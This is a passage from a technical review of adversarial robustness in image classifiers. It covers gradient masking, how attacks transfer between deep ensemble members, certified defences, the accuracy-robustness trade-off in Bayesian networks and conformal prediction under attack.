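The only uncertainty figures reported under attack are for individual MNIST examples. The CNN gave wrong answers with 99.0% and 96.7% confidence, while the random-set network's confidence was 32.6% and 48.3%. There are no such figures for the ensemble, and no NLL or calibration error for any of the four models. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* plots accuracy and NLL against attack strength, but for a Bayesian model. The same plot for a deep ensemble would answer the question much more directly than accuracy tables.

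### When accuracy stays flat

The random-set network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 33 percentage points at ε = 0.005 and then hardly changes. Manchingal explains that the loss and gradient are zero for some correct predictions, so the attacks don't affect those predictions. This describes gradient masking. *REGroup* (2020) lists vanishing gradients as a standard form of gradient masking and recommends gradient-free attacks as a check.

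A rough calculation shows how misleading the flat curve could be. Suppose the 60% of CIFAR-10 images that survived PGD at every ε are the ones with zero gradients. PGD returned those images unchanged, so accuracy on them doesn't measure robustness. On the other 40%, accuracy at ε = 0.005 was under 1%, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary CNN on all images. That 40% may be harder than average, but the random-set network shows no sign of robustness on it.

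The limited number of PGD steps can't explain the random-set network's flat curve, because the curve is flat on CIFAR-10 even between ε = 0.01 and 0.03, where the steps can reach the limit. At larger ε they can't, since ten steps of 1/255 move a pixel by at most 0.039. This is why the CNN and the Bayesian network each have the same MNIST accuracy at ε = 0.04 as at 0.05. The ensemble's accuracy still fell, so its attack may have used a random starting point.

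The attack also targeted the network's training loss, which scores its beliefs about sets, but the prediction depends on the class probabilities computed from those beliefs. A better test would attack the class probabilities directly, try images that fool the ordinary CNN, and increase ε much further. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered the network's MNIST accuracy to 68.3%. If PGD with a similarly large ε still left accuracy near 89%, the attack would clearly be broken.

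Gradient masking can affect ensembles too. One defence, which combines a network's intermediate representations at several noisy image resolutions, had a reported robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking and reduced this to 11% with adapted attacks. The first version of their paper had a bug that made the perturbations ten times too large, so errors in attack code can also make a defence look worse than it is.

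### Why attacks transfer between members

With five members, the ln M bound on an ensemble's NLL is fairly reassuring. If even one member still gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the NLL is at most 1.71, which is better than a uniform guess over ten classes. The bound offers little protection when a perturbation fools all five members, which often happens because networks trained on the same data learn to rely on similar features.

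A linear model shows how much similarity an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker computes FGSM on member a and applies it to member b. Let s be the share of b's total absolute weight that lies on pixels where the two members' weights have the same sign. The attack lowers b's logit by

ε‖w_b‖₁(2s − 1)

If s is one half, as it would be for unrelated networks, b's logit doesn't change. If s is 0.75, the transferred attack is half as strong as a direct one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a related result, that transfer between linear models depends directly on how similar they are.

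The next table applies the formula to five members, each with the clean logit of 2 and total absolute weight of 20 from the earlier two-class example. The attacker uses only one member's gradient, and s is 0.75 for the other four.

| ε | True-class probability, attacked member | True-class probability, other members | Ensemble average | Epistemic uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
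| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Disagreement is greatest around ε = 0.2, where the ensemble has just started to predict the wrong class, but even there it is far below the two-class maximum of 0.69. By ε = 0.5, all five members predict the wrong class with high confidence, and their disagreement has almost disappeared.

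Networks that differ only in their random initialization, as in a standard deep ensemble, seem especially prone to shared failures. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many distinct perturbations of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of networks. On MNIST, a PGD attacker needed fewer perturbations for fully connected networks with different initializations than for a group that mixed fully connected and convolutional architectures, and the difference was substantial at ε = 0.05 in the maximum norm. The mixed group's members may also have been harder to fool individually, which would explain some of the difference.

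Their second experiment separates the two effects better. They trained 20 varied networks further on labels from a single teacher network. An attacker then needed clearly fewer perturbations to fool 85% of the group. Attacks on individual members succeeded about as often as before, so testing each member separately would have missed this change.

### Making members fail differently

*Learning from Peers* (2025) describes some of the main training methods designed to reduce these shared failures. Adaptive Diversity Promoting makes members spread their probability differently over the classes they don't predict. Other methods reduce the overlap between members' gradients, and DVERGE identifies the fragile features each member relies on so that the others can avoid them.

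The gains are modest. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) tested ensembles of eight CNNs at ε = 0.3 under attacks it lists as black-box, meaning the attacker can't use the ensemble's own gradients. On MNIST, DVERGE raised accuracy from 26.4% to 36.9% under FGSM and from 10.5% to 19.6% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference under FGSM (11.0% compared with 10.9%), though an ε of 0.3 is very large for photographs.

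Making each member more robust can make attacks transfer more often between members. The thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that limiting how quickly a network's output can change makes individual members harder to attack but also more alike. *LOTOS* (2024) counters this by training corresponding layers in different members to respond to different directions. Attacks then transferred less often, but each member was slightly less accurate and less robust on its own.

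Another approach is to train more networks than needed and keep those that share the fewest weaknesses. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) trained ten networks and chose five. They used formal verification, which either finds a perturbation within ε that fools both members of a pair or proves that none exists. They ran this check around 200 images that all ten networks classified correctly, then repeatedly swapped out the member that had the most failures in common with the rest. This could significantly improve the ensemble's robust accuracy in their experiments on images of digits and clothing.

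Verification does not depend on the attacker's gradients, so gradient masking can't distort its results. If no pair among five members shares a failure around an image, no allowed perturbation can fool more than one of them, and a majority vote is certain to be right. Averaging their probabilities doesn't guarantee this, because one very confident member that is wrong can outweigh four less confident members that are right. The main limitation is that verification becomes exponentially harder as networks grow, which is why Amir and colleagues checked pairs instead of the whole ensemble.

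Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and calculates a Euclidean distance within which no perturbation can change that answer. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, applied it to ensembles of five CNNs trained with different amounts of noise. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.5, the best of these ensembles had a certified accuracy of 49%, compared with 37% for a single network tested with the same noise.

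A distance of 0.5 is too short to cover the usual attack, because an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 when pixels run from 0 to 1. At a distance of 1.75, certified accuracy was 10% for the best ensembles and 3% for a single network. Shared failures also remained common. Attacks aimed at one member at a time, with ε = 0.03 in the maximum norm, succeeded 46% of the time across Sadig and colleagues' most resistant ensemble. The certificate covers only the predicted class, so an attacker could still change the ensemble's confidence within the certified distance.

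## Is there a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in Bayesian networks, and can training ease it?

Training an ordinary network to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on clean images. Results are mixed on whether Bayesian networks have the same trade-off, and the study with the most favourable results used a flawed attack. Training can ease the trade-off, but a network's predicted probabilities don't always improve along with its accuracy under attack.

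The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks each image during training and fits the network to the attacked version. This can lower accuracy on clean images because some useful evidence is also easy to attack. Suppose a faint texture adds 1.0 to the true class's logit, through pixel weights whose absolute values total 15. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can lower the logit by 1.5 through those pixels, so a network trained this way will tend not to use the texture. It then misclassifies any clean image that it could classify correctly only by using the texture.

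*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) gives an idea of how much adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images. Its wide 34-layer CNN, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm, classified 85.1% of clean images correctly and 51.6% under AutoAttack. The undefended ResNet-18 of Feng and colleagues classified 93.5% of clean images correctly, but no more than 6% under PGD at the same ε.

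### Two opposed findings

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a trade-off between three inference methods: HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. For each method, they estimated the probability that the prediction of a network sampled from the posterior stays the same under attack. They sampled a network, attacked it, recorded whether its prediction changed, and repeated this until the estimate had at most a 7.5% chance of being off by more than 0.075, which takes at most 292 samples per image.

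On MNIST, Cardelli and colleagues used a fully connected network with 512 hidden units. HMC was the most robust under strong attacks, while dropout did well only under weak ones. For most images, nearly all of the dropout samples resisted the attack or nearly all failed, much as a deterministic network would. On two classes of German traffic signs, they used a small CNN with 25 filters. HMC was again the most robust, but in some cases it was less accurate than the other two methods. They concluded that a user who cares only about accuracy might choose dropout, and one who has to limit risk might choose HMC. They saw the same pattern under FGSM and PGD.

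The fuller posterior probably did not cause the loss of accuracy. The MNIST network reached only about 87% accuracy on clean images, which is very low for MNIST, so the HMC sampler may not have run long enough. Each sampled network was also attacked separately. This avoids the averaging error in later studies, but it probably understates the robustness of the averaged prediction, since an attacker would need one perturbation that works on most of the samples at once.

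A year later, Carbone and colleagues reported the opposite relationship. They trained more than 1,000 networks of different sizes and settings on MNIST and FashionMNIST and attacked them with FGSM. Among HMC networks, robustness increased with both accuracy and width. This fits their theory, in which a wide, accurate network is closer to the limit where the attacker's gradient cancels. Deterministic networks showed the usual trade-off, and variational networks tended to show it too. All the networks whose settings they list for this experiment were fully connected.

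The flaws that Feng and colleagues later found in the attack code could have produced this correlation on their own, which weakens the result considerably. Fitting the training data more closely tends to increase a network's logits. When the logits were very large, the gradient vanished in that code, so FGSM left the image unchanged and the network got a perfect robustness score. Feng and colleagues re-examined the two main MNIST networks but not this larger experiment, so it is unclear how much of the correlation would remain with the code corrected. The variational networks are some evidence against this explanation, since they presumably faced the same faulty attack and showed no such correlation.

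Another problem is that the robustness score favours networks that were unsure before the attack. Carbone and colleagues measured robustness as one minus the largest change in any class's probability, averaged over images. Suppose an attack makes one network's answer wrong by lowering the true class's probability from 0.55 to 0.35 and raising a single wrong class's by the same amount. The score is 0.80. If the attack lowers another network's probability for the true class from 0.99 to 0.60, the score is only 0.61, although the answer is still right. This may exaggerate the trade-off among deterministic networks, whose confidence usually rises with their accuracy.

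The two findings could both be true, because they compare different things. HMC networks might become more robust as they become more accurate, yet still be less accurate on the whole than deterministic networks. The later experiments of Bortolussi and colleagues are consistent with this: of the three networks they tested, the HMC network was the most robust and the least accurate on clean images. But when Feng and colleagues used a correct attack, their HMC network on MNIST was as accurate as the deterministic one on clean images and less accurate under FGSM. On this evidence, a fuller posterior doesn't reliably improve robustness, whether or not it lowers accuracy.

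### Putting robustness into the likelihood

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, changed the likelihood, and so changed which networks get the most weight in the posterior. Their robust likelihood mixes the probability of the true class on the clean image with its lowest probability anywhere within a distance η of that image:

p_robust(y | x, w) = λ · p(y | x, w) + (1 − λ) · min p(y | x′, w), over all x′ within η of x

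They mainly used λ = 0.25, so the worst case counts for three quarters. With λ = 1, this is the ordinary likelihood.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow for all but very small networks, so they used interval bound propagation, which gives a lower bound that is quick to compute. It treats each pixel as a range instead of a number and passes the ranges through the network. If a layer's inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs before the activation function have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where W is the layer's weight matrix, |W| contains the absolute values of its entries, and b is its bias. At the last layer, the calculation combines the lowest logit in the true class's range with the highest logit in every other class's range, which is at least as bad as the real worst case.

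Suppose two networks both give a clean image logits of 3 for the true class and 0 for the only other class, so the true class has a probability of 0.95. Within the allowed distance, each of the first network's logits can move by at most 1, and each of the second's by at most 3.5. The worst-case probabilities of the true class are then 0.73 and 0.02, and the robust likelihoods are 0.79 and 0.25. The ordinary likelihood is the same for both networks, but the robust likelihood from this single training image is about three times higher for the first.

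The same bounds can certify the trained network. Wicker and colleagues computed them for each sampled network and averaged the results. If the average lower bound on the true class's probability is above the average upper bound for every other class, no perturbation within the limit can change the prediction.

On MNIST, certified accuracy reached up to 75% for a fully connected network with 512 hidden units at ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm. On FashionMNIST, it reached up to 73% at the same ε. On CIFAR-10, a CNN with two convolutional layers reached about 50% at ε = 1/255. Networks with the standard likelihood had a certified accuracy of zero on MNIST, and so did networks trained on PGD images, although their accuracy under PGD was around 80%. The bounds can be too loose to certify a network that is in fact robust, so a certified accuracy of zero doesn't mean that an attack exists for every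 image.

This is the 2021 paper whose code had the softmax and averaging errors, so its PGD results are unreliable. The errors don't affect its certificates, which don't depend on an attack. The certificates are the most trustworthy robustness results for Bayesian networks in this literature, but they cover only small perturbations, up to a third of the usual limit on MNIST and an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

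How much this training reduces clean accuracy depends on the dataset. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues found similar accuracy with all three kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was around 60%, compared with 93% or more for an undefended ResNet-18, though much of that difference must come from the small network. The balance between accuracy and robustness also depends on λ. For one of the variational methods, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised certified accuracy on MNIST by about 50 percentage points.

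They also report that robust training improved calibration, which they judged by comparing entropy on familiar and unfamiliar images, not by a usual calibration measure. The unfamiliar images were FashionMNIST clothing for the MNIST networks and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. Robust training made the MNIST networks more uncertain about clothing while they stayed confident about digits. The standard CIFAR-10 networks were, surprisingly, more confident about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 photographs, and robust training reversed this for two of the three inference methods. It also raised entropy on the photographs. Their formula averages each sampled network's entropy, so it leaves out disagreement between the networks.

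An operator would learn more from the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which the certificates could bound. Their lower bound on the true class's average probability also gives an upper bound on the NLL under any allowed attack. If that probability is at least 0.4, for example, the NLL is at most 0.92. Wicker and colleagues used the bounds only to certify accuracy.

### Training against a range of attacks

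The robust likelihood assumes the worst possible attacker. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* instead assumes that the defender is unsure what the attacker will do, and describes the attack as a probability distribution over perturbed images. Networks then have higher posterior probability if they give the true class a high probability on average over that distribution. If the distribution shrinks to the single worst attack and the posterior to a single set of weights, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

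In practice Arce and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the probability, which is easier to optimise. This criterion is stricter because a network can't make up for failing badly against one attack by doing well against another. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 under one attack and 0.01 under another, and the two attacks are equally likely, the loss of the average probability is 0.90 but the average loss is 2.41.

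They tested several versions on MNIST with the same Bayesian CNN as their undefended baseline. The mixture model trained on several kinds of attack, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, with varying settings. The noisy one-step model trained on single gradient steps plus random noise. The learned-attacker model trained on attacks generated by a second network. The noisy one-step and learned-attacker models in the table trained on half clean and half attacked images. Standard adversarial training used the same split, with one-step attacks and no added noise.

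The test attacks again had a Euclidean length of 2. Each cell gives accuracy, then NLL, for which a uniform guess scores 2.30.

| Training method | Clean images | After 1 step | After 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 87%, 2.82 | 44%, 7.68 | 14%, 14.90 |
| Noisy one-step | 96%, 0.37 | 81%, 1.70 | 67%, 3.56 |
| Learned attacker | 96%, 0.38 | 81%, 1.91 | 60%, 4.64 |
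| Mixture of attacks | 97%, 0.22 | 86%, 1.25 | 70%, 2.88 |

The mixture model seems to avoid the trade-off in accuracy, but its probabilities on clean data are worse. It was as accurate on clean images as the undefended network, which kept only 32% accuracy after a one-step attack. Its NLL on clean images was 0.22, compared with 0.12 without a defence. In a regression task on the energy efficiency of buildings, the defence raised the clean NLL from 0.64 to 1.50 but hardly changed the size of the errors.

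Accuracy dropped sharply when training left out clean images. When the one-step model trained only on attacked images, its accuracy fell from 96% to 84% on clean images and from 81% to 72% after one attack step. With the learned attacker, leaving out clean images lowered clean accuracy to 59%.

The comparison with standard adversarial training is less convincing than it looks in the table. The baseline's NLL of 2.82 on clean images is worse than that of a uniform guess, so its training probably went wrong. The mixture model also trained on the kinds of attack used in the tests, while the baseline trained only on single-step attacks. A baseline trained on many-step PGD would have been a fairer comparison. MNIST was the only image dataset, so it is unknown whether clean accuracy would hold up as well on photographs.

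After 50 steps, even the best of these models, the mixture model, had a worse average NLL than a uniform guess, although it still classified 70% of the images correctly. Its average NLL on the misclassified images must have been between 4.2 and 9.6, so it still gave their true classes very little probability.

### Do robust accuracy and reliable uncertainty improve together?

Accuracy and NLL under attack often improve together when a defence is added to a network, but not when one defence is compared with another. Arce and colleagues also tried a defence applied after training, which estimates which clean image an attacked one probably came from. It averages the network's predictions on the training images, weighting each image by how likely an attack on it would have produced the image at hand. The better of two versions kept 81% accuracy after 50 attack steps, compared with 70% for the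 mixture model, but its NLL was worse, at 4.10 compared with 2.88. The average NLL of its mistakes was at least 11, compared with at most about 10 for the mixture model.

Part of the reason may be that one or two training images receive almost all of the weight, so the defence would behave like a search for the most similar training image. It would then be hard to fool, but its wrong predictions would be very confident when an attack succeeded. In a selective prediction test on images of digits and clothing, the attack targeted uncertainty as well as accuracy, and the mixture and learned-attacker models did better than this defence at every attack strength.

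The most systematic evidence is a benchmark by Sournac and colleagues, which compares seven kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. None of the networks has a distribution over its weights. The score for selective prediction is the share of all images that a network both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every acceptance rate, so lower is better. It depends on accuracy as well as uncertainty. A network with error rate e would score e/2 if it rejected images at random and e²/2 if it always rejected its wrong predictions first, so one can calculate how much of that gap its uncertainty closes. The table shows this fraction for four of the methods, using the 34-layer CNN, basic data augmentation and AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm.

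| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accepted mistakes under attack | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 95% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 88% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 86% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 94% |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT both penalise differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Networks trained with them were more accurate under attack than those given standard adversarial training, but their uncertainty was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. When either network was trained with a different augmentation, an operator would have had to reject about three quarters of the attacked images to keep errors to 5% of the accepted answers.

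All four networks still ranked their answers far better than chance, whereas the undefended Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues attacked with PGD mostly did worse than chance. Adversarial training limits how far a perturbation of this size can move a prediction, so many mistakes probably end up near a decision boundary, where entropy is high.

The evidential method is Sournac and colleagues' own. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence, which is zero or more. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. Dividing each parameter by their total gives the predicted class probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 9, 0 and 0 gives parameters of 10, 1 and 1, and a top probability of 0.83. With no evidence, each of the three classes gets a probability of one third.

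During training, an attacker looks for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of these parameters, and a penalty on that change teaches the network to keep them stable. On the logarithmic scale, doubling a parameter from 1 to 2 counts as much as doubling it from 10 to 20, so the penalty covers changes in the total evidence as well as in the predicted class. Without the penalty, the average of clean and attacked accuracy fell from 71.5% to 20.1%.

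Evidential training eased the trade-off mainly by recovering clean accuracy. In the table, it is 3.1 percentage points more accurate than IKL-AT on clean images and 0.8 points less accurate under attack. Across four types of augmentation, the average of clean and attacked accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.0% under 20-step PGD, and by about as much under 100-step PGD. The method also had the fewest accepted mistakes. It had fewer than standard adversarial training because it made fewer mistakes overall, since the two methods' uncertainty ranked answers about equally well. The benchmark's main measures cover accuracy and ranking, so they don't show whether log-likelihood also improved.

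### Correcting the uncertainty after training

Conformal prediction replaces a trained network's single answer with a set of classes, without retraining the network. The user chooses how often the set should contain the true class, such as 90% of the time, and runs the network on held-out calibration images. If the network assigns the true class a probability of at least 0.2 on 90% of those images, the set for a new image contains every class that reaches 0.2. About 90% of these sets will contain the true class if the new images resemble the calibration images, but an attack breaks that condition.

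Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, restored coverage, the rate at which prediction sets contain the true class, by attacking the calibration images too. They used FGSM in the maximum norm on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with a 50-layer CNN and a vision transformer, neither of them Bayesian. A stronger attack on the calibration images lowers the threshold for including a class, so the sets grow and coverage rises. With a calibration perturbation of 8/255 or 16/255, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% over a range of test perturbations around the calibration value. Their theory, which assumes small perturbations, predicts that stronger calibration attacks shift this range without widening it, but in the experiments it also widened.

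The size of the sets depends directly on log-likelihood. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the probability that corresponds to the 90th percentile of the NLL on the attacked calibration images. If that percentile is 10, the set has to include every class with a probability above about 1 in 22,000. That might be nearly all of them, which would make the set reliable but useless.

Qian and Xing found that adversarial training made the prediction sets substantially smaller. Their explanation assumes that the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, which is unlikely under attack because gradient attacks tend to concentrate it on one wrong class. The coverage holds only for the kind of attack used in calibration. An attacker who takes 40 steps instead of one would probably push the true class below the threshold on many more images, and coverage would fall below the target.
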